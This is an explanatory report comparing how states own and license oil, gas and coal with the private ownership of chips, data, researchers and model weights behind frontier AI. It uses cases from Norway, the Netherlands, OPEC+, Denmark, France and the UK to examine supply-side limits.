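# State ownership of oil, gas and coal compared with private control of the inputs to frontier AI

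## What a supply-side limit is and why ownership matters

Most governments own the oil, gas and coal under their territory. Companies need the state's permission to extract these fuels, so a government can limit extraction by refusing permission. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Private companies own most of the chips and trained models behind it, hold much of the data, and employ most of the researchers. They don't need a government's permission to use these inputs, so a government could not slow frontier AI's growth by withholding permission.

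A supply-side limit is a policy that restricts how much of something people produce, rather than how much they use. If the limit depends on an owner's refusal to allow production, it lasts only as long as the owner keeps refusing. In Colombia, for example, the government stopped awarding new oil and gas exploration contracts under President Gustavo Petro, according to PBS News' *Coalition to move away from fossil fuels presses ahead without Colombia* (2026). Petro's successor, Abelardo de la Espriella, took office in August 2026 promising to revive exploration, and the new environment minister has argued that the restrictions on gas development contributed to shortages that pushed some industries onto dirtier fuels.

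A demand-side limit works on the buyer. The usual example is an emissions fee, which makes whoever burns the fuel pay for each tonne of carbon dioxide, and so burn less of it. Under ideal conditions, it would not matter whether a government limited supply or demand. Asheim and Harstad (2026), in *Complementary Climate Policies for Supply and Demand*, show that the choice matters once countries can free-ride on one another. If a group of countries taxes emissions and buys less oil, the world price falls, and any country that leaves the group can burn cheap oil. A supply-side limit on its own raises the price instead, which rewards producers elsewhere for pumping more. Asheim and Harstad conclude that a climate treaty needs a balance of both limits to be stable.

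The Fossil Fuel Non-Proliferation Treaty initiative campaigns for an international agreement to limit the supply of fossil fuels. Cunningham (2022), in *What Is the Fossil Fuel Non-Proliferation Treaty?*, describes its three pillars: no new fossil fuel projects, a gradual wind-down of existing production, and help for the countries and workers who depend on it. Thirty countries are now developing the treaty, according to the Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative's *COP31 deadlock on fossil fuels and finance*, though no binding text exists yet. In *Best Practice Elements of Roadmaps for a Global Just Transition* (2026), the Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative asks producer countries for, at a minimum, a "commitment to issue no new exploration or extraction licences". This request assumes that companies need a licence before they can drill or mine, which is usually true for oil, gas and coal.

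### Owning, licensing and regulating

Saying that a state "controls" its oil conflates three powers: owning, licensing and regulating. They are easier to tell apart with a car. The owner decides who may borrow it and can refuse without a reason. The state does not own the car, but it licenses the driver and regulates driving through speed limits that apply to everyone on the road.

The word "licence" causes part of the confusion because it covers both an owner's permission and a government's. Scott, in *Licensing as a Tool of Regulation and Governance*, traces the government's version back to private property. An owner gives someone else a limited right to part of what they own, as when a landowner lets someone enter the land or a playwright lets someone perform a play. Governments adapted this device and backed it with their monopoly on legitimate coercion. A state licence to practise law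 depends on a statute that forbids unlicensed people to practise, so the state doesn't need to own anything to issue one.

Scott gives the conventional definition of regulation as systematic government oversight of an activity by reference to rules. Licensing is a heavy form of it. A business needs permission before it can operate, and must then meet the licence's conditions. The state monitors the business, and revoking the licence can close it. Registration is lighter, since businesses only have to submit their names and contact details. "Negative licensing" is also lighter, and lets anyone carry on a trade until the state bars them. Britain treated estate agents this way under a 1979 act.

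In practice, state and private ownership differ in what happens when the government does nothing. Oil in an unlicensed state-owned field stays in the ground, while a company that owns a building full of chips can train whatever it likes. A government that objects to the training will need a statute, an agency to enforce it and, in some legal systems, money to compensate the owner.

A state that owns fossil fuels does not necessarily want to limit their extraction. Scott points out that states typically license natural resources to promote their development and collect payments, and that the licence often obliges its holder to exploit the deposit. Governments established their control over fossil fuels mainly to get the fuel out, and the idea of using that control to limit extraction for the sake of the climate is newer.

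A state can also license what it does not own. Many European governments sold their electricity, gas and telephone companies and then issued licences to the private operators, keeping some control. The absence of state ownership in AI therefore does not by itself rule out a licence, but introducing one would require legislation.

### What goes into frontier AI

Six inputs matter most:

- Chips are the specialised processors that do the arithmetic of training and running a model.
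- Data centres are the buildings that house and cool those chips, and they consume electricity on an industrial scale.
- Researchers design the models and run the experiments that improve them.
- Data is the text, code, images and other material from which a model learns.
- Methods are the algorithms and engineering know-how that determine how much capability a developer gets out of a given amount of hardware.
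- Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever has a copy can run the model on suitable hardware.

Weights are a product of training, but they belong on the list because everything done with the model afterwards, including further training, starts from them.

Chips and data centres together supply compute, the computing capacity used to train and run AI models. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), ranks compute above the other inputs, partly because OpenAI spends nearly ten times as much on it as on salaries. The essay acknowledges that some people consider talent and data equally important. Spending is also an imperfect guide to importance, since a method that costs little to write down can greatly reduce the hardware needed.

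### Five questions to ask of each input

Refusing a licence limits oil production because of several facts about oil, only one of which concerns the law. Five questions help distinguish these facts, and they apply equally well to chips and researchers.

1. Is the state's permission needed by default, before anyone passes a new law?
2. Is the input fixed in place?
3. Can the authorities see it and count it?
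4. Does it lack substitutes?
5. Does supply shrink if the state approves nothing new?

A legislature can change what requires permission, but it has much less control over other factors, such as how easy something is to copy. If Parliament required a permit to copy a file, the file would still be just as easy to copy.

Fixity matters because a company refused permission to drill in one country can drill in another, but the deposit stays under the same government. Most of what goes into a planned data centre is not tied to one country. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calculates that computing equipment, which costs about the same everywhere, accounts for the large majority of capital spending on such projects, so national differences in land and labour costs have little effect on their overall economics. Delay matters far more, and in Carnegie's model a one-year delay costs an American facility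 more than a doubling of its electricity price would. A developer who expects a long wait in one country therefore has a strong reason to consider another.

Fossil fuel production is easy to observe. Mines and oil fields are large, relatively few and hard to hide, and producers already measure their output because governments tax it. Licensing can also help, as Scott observes, since a main reason for requiring a licence is often to find out who is doing what, and where. But the state must also have some way of catching people who never apply, or the limit will bind only those who do.

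Scholars of economic warfare have long made this point about substitutes. In *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, Ding and Dafoe (2020) define one class of strategic goods as those that are essential, have few substitutes, and have a supply concentrated enough for an adversary to cut off. Their example is nitrate in the First World War, when a British blockade stopped Germany from importing the Chilean nitrates it needed for explosives. Germany scaled up the production of nitrates from nitrogen in the air and fought on until 1918. A shortage gives people a reason to look for substitutes, so limiting an input that has none today may lead someone to develop one. In AI, better methods can partly replace chips. IAPS cites DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024 that matched OpenAI's GPT-4 at roughly a tenth of the training cost, thanks to more efficient algorithms and better chips.

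The last question, whether supply shrinks, is the easiest to overlook. Oil fields produce less as they are depleted. The International Energy Agency's (IEA) *The Implications of Oil and Gas Field Decline Rates* puts the average annual decline after peak output, with continued investment, at 2.7% for supergiant oil fields and more than 11.6% for small ones. The IEA estimates that if all investment in existing fields stopped, world oil production would fall by an average of 8% a year over the next decade, an annual loss greater than the combined output of Brazil and Norway.

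A government that stops issuing new licences leaves the old ones in force, and companies go on drilling under them, so the 8% does not measure the effect of refusing licences. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The International Energy Agency Acknowledges the Need for More Oil and Gas* reports an IEA finding that the time from exploration licence to first commercial production has grown to 20 years, although one field in Guyana took five. A refusal today may therefore not affect output until the 2040s. Even so, existing fields deplete, so the limit tightens without anyone having to close a working well.

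A freeze on new approvals would affect AI differently from oil in two opposing ways. Model weights do not deplete, so existing models would remain as capable as before. But the AI industry is growing much faster than oil. *The 2010s oil bust could tell us AI's future* (Axios, 2025), which compares the two as investment booms, lists among the limits of the analogy that oil companies serve a market that grows incrementally, while AI companies serve one that grows exponentially. If that growth continues, most of the compute that developers will want in a few years does not exist yet. A freeze on new capacity would then soon hold the industry well below its planned growth, even though the existing stock had barely shrunk.

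### Who has compared AI with oil, and why

People often compare AI to oil, but most who do are interested in securing supply or in the balance of power between countries, and few are interested in restraining production.

Ding and Dafoe judge which technologies deserve attention from the top of government by multiplying three factors: how important an asset is, how far its benefits and risks extend beyond the firms or militaries that handle it, and "nationalization". By nationalization they mean the degree to which those side effects set one nation's interests against another's, not public ownership, so an asset can score highly on all three factors even if it is entirely privately owned.

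*Digital oil* (Russell and McGravey, 2025) argues that oil is a better guide to AI and chips than the more common analogy with nuclear technology. It cites parallels in private-sector dominance, geopolitical competition, fragile supply chains and the need for regulation, and its recommendations include new international bodies to oversee access to the raw materials for chips. The paper focuses on American national security, and its commercial parallel is fair because private companies have long dominated the American oil business. The parallel is weaker for oil still in the ground, which in most countries belongs to the state until a company extracts it under licence, whereas chips have no comparable stage of state ownership.

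Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026), in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, compare the companies that now sell "sovereign AI" to governments with the American and British oil companies that operated in the Middle East in the twentieth century, before the host states nationalised the industry. They worry that buyers of sovereign AI will end up as dependent as the oil states once were. They acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect, because oil has to be produced where it is found, while the AI industry presents AI as something any country can develop. Oil companies also came to governments to gain access to a resource, whereas AI companies offer one. This weakens the government's bargaining position, since it may be left with very little if it turns an AI company down, while an oil state that refused an oil company still had its oil. Yew and colleagues add that the sales pitch can obscure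 what the companies extract in return.

Two think tanks also appear to disagree about how geography affects control of compute. In *If Compute is the New Oil, War in the Gulf* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2026), Mona Yacoubian and Sam Zabin observe that compute, unlike oil, has no single geographic point of capture and depends on several chokepoints, including chips, software, energy and data centres. They think this rules out the dominance that oil embargoes once gave and leaves more limited, conditional leverage. IAPS calls compute controllable in the way oil was, and argues that production of the most advanced chips is even more concentrated than oil production.

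Both can be right. The concentration IAPS describes is in a handful of companies, and the few governments with jurisdiction over them have leverage that other governments lack. The United States has used this leverage to restrict China's access to advanced chips through export controls. But export controls only determine who may buy chips and don't limit how many the manufacturers make.

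## How states own the subsoil and license extraction

A government that owns an oil deposit can limit production itself because it holds the subsoil title, the legal ownership of minerals in the ground. Someone else may own the surface. Individual ownership of minerals is relatively unusual worldwide, according to *Mineral resource ownership* (Haynes, 2023).

Owning the subsoil gives a government the most power at the start of a project. The government can refuse a first licence without taking anything from anyone, because nobody else has a right to the oil. Each later approval gives a company rights that are harder to withdraw.

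### How minerals came to belong to the state

Legal traditions differ on who initially owns minerals. *The Perennial Questions of Ownership, Mineral Rights and Land Rights* contrasts English common law, which presumes that a landowner owns the strata below, with civil law countries, where the rule has been state ownership. Medieval Castile is an early example of state ownership. Graulau (2011) explains in *Ownership of mines and taxation in Castilian laws* that its mines belonged to the crown whether or not anyone had discovered them, and that only the sovereign could grant mining rights. Spain took this rule to its American colonies, and the republics that replaced them largely kept it.

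England came close to a similar rule. In the 1560s Elizabeth I's government wanted copper for bronze and brass cannon, and German miners working under a Crown licence found ore near Keswick, on land that the earl of Northumberland claimed. The earl had his men block the mine, and the Crown sued him for trespass. Legal History Miscellany's *The Most Excellent Things are the King’s?* (2026) recounts the resulting Case of Mines (1568). The Crown's lawyers argued that all gold and silver in the ground belonged to the monarch, who needed treasure to defend the realm and metal to mint coins. They added that a subject richer than the king would seldom obey him. They also argued that copper ore should belong to the monarch because it contains traces of gold and silver. Nine of the twelve judges agreed, while three thought the relative value of the metals should matter. After the Revolution of 1688,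 Parliament reversed the ruling for copper, tin, iron and lead.

Britain therefore needed statutes to bring its fuels into state ownership. A 1918 act gave the Crown the right to control and license oil drilling, according to HMRC's *The taxation of the UK oil industry*. The *Petroleum (Production) Act 1934* then gave the Crown ownership of any petroleum it did not already own. Britain had found very little oil by then, and nobody suspected large deposits offshore, so landowners lost a right that hardly any of them had used. In a 2010 case about an oil reservoir under a private estate, the UK Supreme Court confirmed that the company that owned the estate, Bocardo, had never had any right to drill for that oil.

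Coal was harder for the state to take over than oil because landlords were already making money from it. British landlords owned the coal and collected a royalty on whatever the mining companies dug, according to the UK Data Service. The *Coal Act 1938* transferred all unworked coal to a public commission, and by 1946 the authorities had met more than 26,000 compensation claims from 13,000 owners. Taking ownership of a resource costs a state less before an industry exists than afterwards. The inputs to frontier AI already have owners, so they resemble British coal in 1938 more than British oil in 1934.

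At sea there were no landowners to compensate. A 1958 Geneva convention recognised coastal states' rights to the resources of their continental shelves. In 1964 Britain passed legislation vesting its offshore rights, except those to coal, in the Crown.

Section 2 of the UK's Petroleum Act 1998, in *Part I Petroleum*, gives the Crown "the exclusive right of searching and boring for and getting petroleum". Norway's Petroleum Act, which appears in English as the Norwegian Offshore Directorate's *Act 29 November 1996 No. 72 relating to petroleum activities* (1996), gives the state "the proprietary right to subsea petroleum deposits". Although the British clause reserves an activity and the Norwegian one reserves the deposit itself, in both countries a company that wants to drill has no right to the oil until the state grants one.

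### Nationalisation and Resolution 1803

Other governments took back rights that their predecessors had granted to foreign companies. In 1923 Mexico and the United States agreed to treat foreign companies' oil titles as concessions from the Mexican government rather than as outright ownership. President Lázaro Cárdenas nationalised the industry on that basis in 1938, according to EBSCO, a reference publisher. Mexico's Pemex was one of the first national oil companies, which states own or control. Argentina had founded its own, YPF, in the 1920s. Most of the others date from a wave of nationalism in the 1970s, according to *IOCs to NOCs* (Davis, 2026).

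By then these governments could cite an international principle. In 1952 Chile proposed that a people's right to self-determination should include permanent sovereignty over its natural wealth. According to the United Nations' *Permanent Sovereignty over Natural Resources*, the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 1803 ten years later by 87 votes to 2, with 12 abstentions. General Assembly resolutions do not bind states as treaties do, but in 2005 the International Court of Justice recognised the principle as customary international law.

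Under the UN General Assembly resolution *Permanent sovereignty over natural resources* (1962), a state has more freedom before it authorises an investment than afterwards. Peoples and nations may freely decide the rules on "the authorization, restriction or prohibition" of exploration and development, so forbidding extraction is as legitimate as allowing it. Once a state has authorised an investment, the terms of the authorisation and international law also apply. The state must observe in good faith the investment agreements it freely entered into, and it must pay "appropriate compensation" if it expropriates the investor.

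### Four ways to get the oil out

A state that owns oil can let a private company extract it under a licence, a production-sharing contract or a service contract, or have a national oil company do so. The table gives typical terms, though contracts vary a good deal.

| Form | Who owns the oil | Who bears the exploration risk | Who sets the volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concession or licence | The state in the ground, the company once it has produced it | The company | The company proposes, and the state approves if the law lets it |
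| Production-sharing contract | The state, until the company receives its share at an agreed delivery point | The company, which recovers its costs only from oil it produces | Usually a joint committee or the national oil company, through yearly work programmes |
| Service contract | The state throughout | The state, unless the company is paid only on success | The state or its national oil company |
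| National oil company working alone | The state or its company throughout | The state | The government, through its company |

Concessions are the oldest form. Early ones could cover most of a country for decades and left the pace of production largely to the company. In 1901, Persia gave William Knox D'Arcy, a British investor, exclusive oil rights over most of its territory for 60 years. Modern licences cover much smaller areas and come with more conditions.

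Indonesia pioneered the production-sharing contract in the 1960s. Such a contract might let the company keep up to 40 of every 100 barrels to recover its costs. If the company keeps all 40 and the two sides split the remaining 60 barrels 70:30 in the state's favour, the state gets 42 barrels and the company gets 58. If the company finds no oil, it bears the loss. Under a service contract, the company owns none of the oil and earns a fee instead. Some foreign companies in Iraq have earned a fee for each barrel they produce.

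States also combine these forms. Norway issues licences to private companies but can reserve a share of a licence for itself. A wholly state-owned company manages that share, and the state pays its part of the costs and collects its part of the revenue.

A government can decline to sign any of these agreements, but once it signs, its freedom depends on the type of agreement. Under a licence, it relies on whatever powers the petroleum law gives it over existing fields. Under a production-sharing or service contract, it may also have to answer to an arbitration tribunal if it breaks the agreed terms. A government that uses only its own company can order that company to produce less.

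### How much oil national oil companies hold

National oil companies accounted for half of the world's oil and gas production in 2024 and control close to 60% of reserves, according to the IEA's *Advancing Methane Emissions Reductions by National Oil Companies*. In the Middle East, they produce around 85% of the region's oil and gas. Saudi Aramco and the National Iranian Oil Company together produce roughly as much as the seven Western majors combined, a group that includes ExxonMobil, Shell and BP.

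Other estimates are slightly higher. *The Hidden Half* (2026), commissioned by the campaign network Global Gas and Oil Network, puts the share at 55% of production and two-thirds of known reserves. The Natural Resource Governance Institute's *Santa Marta* also puts it at more than half of production and adds that it is likely to rise. The estimates may differ because the organisations count different partly state-owned companies.

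These figures understate how much oil states own, because they leave out deposits that a government owns but licenses to private companies. They are also weak evidence of whether a government would want to limit output. In Azerbaijan, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia, the revenue of national oil companies exceeds a third of GDP, according to the IEA. These governments can order their own companies to cut production, but any lost income comes out of their budgets.

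### One field from opening to closure

The discovery of Ekofisk, in the Norwegian part of the North Sea, started Norway's oil industry in earnest. Norway licensed the field under its 1960s rules, so the dates below are Ekofisk's, but the powers and obligations are those the current Petroleum Act would apply to a new field.

The American company Phillips Petroleum asked to explore the waters off Norway before Norway had formally claimed the seabed. Norwegian Petroleum Museum historians write that foreign ministry lawyers thought international law already gave Norway the rights, but wanted a royal decree to confirm them. According to *Norway proclaims sovereignty over NCS* (Meland, 2017), the decree of 31 May 1963 claimed the continental shelf as far out as the water's depth allowed exploitation, up to the median line with other states. A law passed the following month vested the resources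 in the state. Phillips had never had a right to drill there, so it lost nothing when the state took ownership.

#### Opening the area

Today no petroleum activity can begin in an area until the Storting, Norway's parliament, has opened it. The ministry first assesses the likely environmental, economic and social effects and gives interested parties at least three months to comment. The Storting can refuse to open the area without owing anyone compensation, because nobody holds rights there yet.

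Norway now opens its shelf step by step, but its first offer, announced on 13 April 1965, covered 278 of the 315 blocks in its sector, according to the trade magazine Oilfield Technology. It held back only the blocks along the boundary with Denmark and Sweden.

#### The exploration licence

In Norway, an exploration licence, officially called a "survey licence" in English, lets a company collect geological data, normally for three years. It is not exclusive, and it gives the company no priority when the government awards production rights. If those rights go to a competitor, the Petroleum Act expressly rules out any liability to the surveying company or any refund of its fees. Meland's *Act relating to Exploration for and Exploitation of Submarine Natural Resources* recounts that the first licences of this kind, in 1963, also allowed seismic surveys but not drilling.

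The government can therefore refuse a survey licence, or grant one and refuse everything that follows, without owing the company anything.

#### The licensing round

A company needs a production licence to drill, and the licence covers both exploration wells and production. Companies usually apply in a licensing round. Norway holds annual rounds for mature areas and less frequent ones for frontier areas, where it prefers to see the results of some wells before offering more blocks, according to Norwegian Petroleum's *The Petroleum Act and the licensing system*, a government guide. The 1965 round drew eleven applications, and the government awarded 22 licences covering 78 of the 278 blocks on offer, according to Energy Voice, a news site.

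The government must choose between applicants by objective criteria that it announces in advance, which protects companies against favouritism. But under section 3-5 of the Act, it "is not obliged to grant any production licence" on the basis of the applications it receives. It can reject them all and owe the companies nothing, even though they have spent money preparing their bids.

In mature areas, a refusal would break with established practice. Once the authorities add acreage to the annual rounds, they normally keep it there, so companies may expect to be able to apply for it every year, although they have no right to receive a licence.

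#### The production licence

The government has less freedom to refuse a company once it has awarded it a production licence. The licence holder has the exclusive right to explore, drill and produce in its area, and owns the oil it produces. In return, the holder commits to a work programme with deadlines, which may include drilling wells.

The first period lasts up to ten years. Under section 3-9 of the Petroleum Act, a company that has done the required work and met its other conditions may then demand an extension, generally of up to 30 years and in some cases of up to 50. The government therefore can't refuse to renew such a company's licence when the first period ends. The ministry can postpone exploration drilling or development, but the company can then normally require an extension as long as the delay, and it pays a reduced area fee or none for the extra time.

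#### Approval of the development plan

A company that discovers oil or gas in Norway must submit a development plan before it can start building. The plan must cover the project's economics, technology, safety and environmental effects, and how the company will eventually dispose of the installations. The ministry can refuse the plan or approve only some of its stages, and major projects go to the Storting, Norway's parliament, before the ministry decides.

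The company may not start construction or sign substantial contracts before approval unless the ministry consents. This rule also protects the government, because it limits how much money the company can lose if approval is refused. Even so, by then the company has paid for surveys and wells, holds an exclusive licence and knows roughly what the deposit is worth.

The section on development plans does not mention compensation, so a company whose plan the ministry rejected would have to base a claim on other law. Under a different section, the ministry may revoke the licence of a company that refuses an order to develop a deposit, but the state must then reimburse the company's survey and exploration drilling costs for that deposit. A company that wanted to produce but was prevented could reasonably ask for at least as much.

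#### The production permit

Norway's Ekofisk field began producing in 1971. Under the country's current rules, the ministry approves a field's production schedule before it approves the development plan or at the same time, then sets how much the field may produce over fixed periods. It normally follows the schedule the company used in its plan.

Section 4-4 of the Petroleum Act allows the government to impose a different production schedule, for one field or several, when "important interests of society" require it. If it cuts production, the ministry must try to spread the reduction proportionately among the fields concerned, giving special consideration to long-term gas contracts and to fields that cross a border. The section does not provide for compensation. The government can therefore limit supply from fields that companies already operate, although the companies keep their licences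 and can produce the remaining oil later.

Revoking a licence is much harder. The Act lets the government do so for serious or repeated violations, false information in the application or the holder's bankruptcy. It does not list a change in climate policy as a ground.

#### Closure

The company must submit a decommissioning plan two to five years before its licence expires or a facility shuts down permanently. The ministry decides what happens to the installations, and the company must carry out that decision even if its licence has expired. A company that sold its share earlier may still have to pay for decommissioning if the buyer does not. An international agreement for the north-east Atlantic prohibits leaving disused installations in place, with limited exceptions, according to Norwegian Petroleum.

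At this stage the government can also order a company to continue production when that would benefit society economically, and must give it at least six months to present a plan. This power reflects the purpose of the Act, which requires companies to recover as much of the petroleum in each deposit as possible. When a licence ends, the state may take over the fixed installations, and the government decides whether to pay for them.

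### The five questions for oil, gas and coal

In most countries, extraction requires the state's permission by default. The main exception is the United States, where private ownership of oil and gas is the norm, according to Chambers and Partners' *Oil & Gas 2026* (2026). State ownership of coal is sometimes fairly recent, as in Britain.

Deposits of oil, gas and coal are fixed in place, but oil and gas, unlike coal, can flow underground. A company on one side of a border may therefore be able to drain an oil or gas field that extends to the other side. Britain and Norway prepared for this in a 1965 agreement, which HMRC says requires the two governments to try to agree on how to exploit a shared field and divide the proceeds.

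Authorities can see and measure the extraction of oil, gas and coal. Operators weigh coal by the truck or railway car and meter oil and gas. Haynes points out that all these methods are somewhat inaccurate and leave room for dishonesty, which leads to disputes over royalties. Such errors matter to an owner who is paid by the tonne, but they are far too small to hide a working oil field or coal mine.

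The main weakness of fossil fuels as a lever is that they have substitutes. When one government refuses to license extraction, producers elsewhere can make up for the lost supply. Clean energy is also a substitute, but it helps a government that wants to cut emissions, because people can use less oil without going short of energy. The Global Gas and Oil Network reports that electrification is already reducing oil and gas demand, led by China's shift to electric vehicles.

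If a state approves no new oil and gas extraction, supply shrinks, though existing licences slow the effect, in Norway often by decades. Coal mines don't lose pressure as oil fields do, so a mine can maintain its output until it has dug all the coal it is permitted to. National coal production therefore falls as individual mines run out.

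## What governments have done with the licensing power

Governments have limited oil and gas production in two main ways. Some have ordered companies to pump less from working fields, usually to raise the price of oil. These orders can take effect within weeks. Governments concerned about the climate have more often refused new licences. A refusal can take decades to affect output, and a later government can reverse it.

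### Norway's cuts to support the oil price

On 17 December 2001 Norway announced that it would cut oil production by 150,000 barrels a day for the first six months of 2002. Prices had fallen that autumn, and the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) wanted to take 1.5 million barrels a day off the market. Oil & Gas Journal's *Market watch* (2001) reports that OPEC's cut depended on large producers outside the group together giving up 500,000 barrels a day, so that they would not gain market share at its expense. Norway's cut was 30% of that. The Associated Press' *OPEC delays decision to cut production until Dec. 28* reports that Norwegian officials called the decision unilateral, but that OPEC welcomed it and arranged to meet in Cairo on 28 December to discuss its own cut.

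Norway could cut output quickly because the ministry already set each field's production. The ministry usually issued production permits for a year at a time (Equinor, 2002), so it only had to allow smaller volumes. In March 2002 Statoil, the state-controlled oil company now called Equinor, was holding back production at several fields, including Norne and Gullfaks.

Norway's oil production fell by about 5% between December and January, according to Statistics Norway's *Decline in oil production* (2002). It averaged 3.02 million barrels a day over the half-year, exactly as the government had promised, according to *Norway Sets Out Future Oil And Gas Exploration And Production Policy* (2002) in the energy newsletter MEES. The government measured its cut of 150,000 barrels a day against its own forecast of 3.17 million, so the size of the cut depends on the accuracy of that forecast. But the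 drop in January suggests that companies did pump less.

The government lifted the limit at the end of June because prices had recovered and it expected demand to grow, according to the Associated Press' *Norway to lift production from 1.5 million to 1.2 million bpd* (2002). The volumes in that headline are badly wrong.

Norway used the same power in 2020, when the pandemic caused demand for oil to collapse. The Norwegian Government's *Reducing oil production on the Norwegian Continental Shelf* (2020) announced a cut of 250,000 barrels a day in June and 134,000 in the second half of the year, and delays to several new fields. Companies initially cut more than the government asked. Over June and July, production was 52,000 barrels a day below the level Norway had committed to, according to the Norwegian Government's *Norwegian oil production cuts in July* (2020).

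Because companies could sell the oil later, Norway was postponing production in both cases rather than giving it up.

### The Groningen gas field

The Dutch government used a similar power to permanently close Groningen, Europe's largest gas field, in the north of the country. A joint venture of Shell and ExxonMobil operated the field. Extracting the gas compacted the rock and caused earthquakes. The strongest, of magnitude 3.6, damaged houses around the village of Huizinge in August 2012.

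In January 2013 the Dutch mining regulator advised the government to reduce production at the Groningen gas field as quickly as realistically possible. The minister, Henk Kamp, commissioned studies first, and the field produced about 54 billion cubic metres that year, more than in 2012. Kamp announced the first cap in January 2014, at 42.5 billion cubic metres for the year. He lowered it to 30 billion for 2015, and after residents and local authorities went to court, the highest Dutch administrative court imposed a temporary limit of 27 billion. Later caps lowered the limit to 24 billion and then 21.6 billion.

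In 2018, after another damaging earthquake, the Dutch government decided to end production at the Groningen gas field by 2030. It later brought the date forward, capped production at 2.8 billion cubic metres for the year to October 2023, and stopped regular production on 1 October 2023. A law closed the field permanently in April 2024.

The government had full legal control over production but could not simply shut the Groningen field in 2013, because millions of boilers and cookers in the Netherlands and neighbouring countries could only burn its unusually low-energy gas. The Dutch had to make a substitute by adding nitrogen to imported gas, and users abroad had to convert their equipment.

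Groningen also differs from the Norwegian cases because the people who wanted the limit lived above the field and were suffering the damage. They kept up the pressure through several changes of minister. The benefits of a climate limit are spread across the world, so it rarely has such determined local support.

### OPEC+ quotas

Producer states regularly limit supply, usually to raise the price. OPEC assigns its members production quotas, and since 2016 it has coordinated output with Russia and other exporters in a wider group, OPEC+. The quotas are agreements between governments, so each government has to get the companies on its territory to comply. This is easiest where a national oil company produces most of the oil.

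In April 2020, OPEC+ agreed to its largest cut, removing 9.7 million barrels a day in May and June, roughly a tenth of world supply. Most members had to produce 23% less than an agreed baseline. Saudi Arabia and Russia each had a baseline of 11 million barrels a day, so each had to cut to about 8.5 million. The group later restored production in stages, cut again from late 2022 and began raising output again in April 2025.

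Cutting production can raise revenue if the price rises enough. Suppose a group of exporters sells 100 barrels at $60 each and earns $6,000. If it sells only 95 barrels and the price rises to $66, it earns $6,270 and still has five barrels in the ground. A small producer usually can't raise its revenue this way alone, because its cut barely moves the world price. Norway produced only about 2% of the world's oil in 2020, so its cut made financial sense mainly because much larger producers were cutting too.

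Each member also has a reason to cheat, since it gains most when the others cut production and it does not. Iraq and Kazakhstan have repeatedly exceeded their quotas. In 2025 Kazakhstan's energy minister said that the government could not order cuts at the country's three largest projects because foreign companies led them. Kazakhstan owns its subsoil, but its long-term agreements left it with less control over production than Saudi Arabia has through its state-owned company.

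OPEC+ is good evidence that states can limit oil supply on a large scale, but much weaker evidence that they would do so for the climate. This is because its members want to earn more from their oil over time, and a climate limit would require them to leave some of it unsold.

### Refusals in France, Denmark and the United Kingdom

A French law of December 2017 stopped the government from awarding new oil and gas exploration permits and set 2040 as the general end date for production. Companies that already held exploration permits kept the right to apply for a production concession if they found oil or gas. France produced only about 1% of the oil it used, so the law kept little oil off the market and cost the government little.

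In December 2020 a broad majority in Denmark's parliament agreed to cancel the country's eighth licensing round, hold no more, and end production in 2050. Denmark was then the largest oil producer in the European Union, although its output of about 100,000 barrels a day was small by world standards. The government estimated the cost at 13 billion kroner, about $2 billion. Companies were already losing interest, and the French company Total had withdrawn its application two months earlier.

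The Danish decision left existing licences in force. Tyra, the country's largest gas field, closed for reconstruction in 2019 and reopened in 2024, so Denmark's gas production rose after the state had stopped offering new licences.

The United Kingdom is trying to put its own refusal to grant new licences into law. The Energy Independence Bill would end new licences to explore new oil and gas fields (Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, *Energy reforms to cut bills and put power back in people's hands*, 2026) by removing the regulator's power to issue them (Enerdata, *The UK moves to legally ban new North Sea oil and gas*, 2026). The government introduced the bill in the House of Commons on 4 November 2026 (UK Parliament, *Energy Independence Bill*, 2026), and it is not yet law.

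The policy has so far continued through a change of Labour prime minister. Keir Starmer's government set out how it would manage existing fields in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *North Sea Future Plan for fair, managed and prosperous transition* (2025), and Andy Burnham's government is taking the legislation through Parliament.

The bill would still allow more drilling through new "Transitional Energy Certificates", which cover areas that companies have already explored. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero estimates that the certificates could allow production of around 60 million barrels of oil. The government is also approving fields that already have licences. Two weeks before it introduced the bill, it cleared the Jackdaw gas field to start production. Jackdaw should raise domestic gas production by around 6% at its peak and last up to 11 years, according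 to the department's *Jackdaw gas field gets green light* (2026).

The government faces a harder decision on the Rosebank oilfield. It would produce around 70,000 barrels of oil equivalent a day, according to MarineLink's *British Government Approval for Rosebank Oilfield Expected by End of Year* (2026). At that rate, in a little over two years it would produce as much as the government expects from all the new certificates. Climate campaigners challenged the permits for Rosebank and Jackdaw in court, and the developers had to apply again with an assessment of the emissions from burning the fuel. Labour MPs were split on Rosebank, and on 3 December Burnham said a decision would come "soon", according to PoliticsHome's *Government Taking "Extra Time" To Get Rosebank Decision Right, Says PM* (2026).

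The decision on Rosebank will probably affect British output over the next decade more than the ban on new exploration. Rejecting Rosebank is also harder than banning new exploration, because the companies already have a licence and have spent money on the field.

### Why refusing new licences works slowly

Output from an ageing oil field falls by a roughly similar percentage each year. If the field produces Q0 today and loses a share d of its output every year, then after t years it produces:

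Q(t) = Q0(1 − d)^t

For d, the IEA gives two kinds of decline rate. Observed rates measure how fast output has fallen at fields past their peak while companies kept investing in them, for example by drilling extra wells. Natural rates estimate how fast output would fall if all investment stopped. The table applies the formula to both.

| Source of supply | Does investment continue? | Annual decline | Output left after ten years |
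|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional oil fields, world | Yes | 5.6% | 56% |
| Conventional oil fields, Middle East | Yes | 1.8% | 83% |
| Conventional oil fields, Europe | Yes | 9.7% | 36% |
| Conventional gas fields, world | Yes | 6.8% | 49% |
| All oil, world | No | 8% | 43% |
| All gas, world | No | 9% | 39% |

The 5.6% and 8% rates cover different sets of fields, so the gap between them reflects more than the effect of investment. The 8% rate includes shale and other unconventional oil, which declines much faster, and fields that have not yet reached their peak.

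Companies keep investing in existing fields after a government refuses new licences, so observed decline rates predict output better than rates that assume no further investment. Even the observed rates may be too high for a country where some licensed fields have yet to open. Direct caps on production can reduce output much faster. The Dutch government shut the Groningen gas field in 2023. If the field had declined from 2013 at the world average for gas fields, it would still have been producing about 27 billion cubic metres that year.

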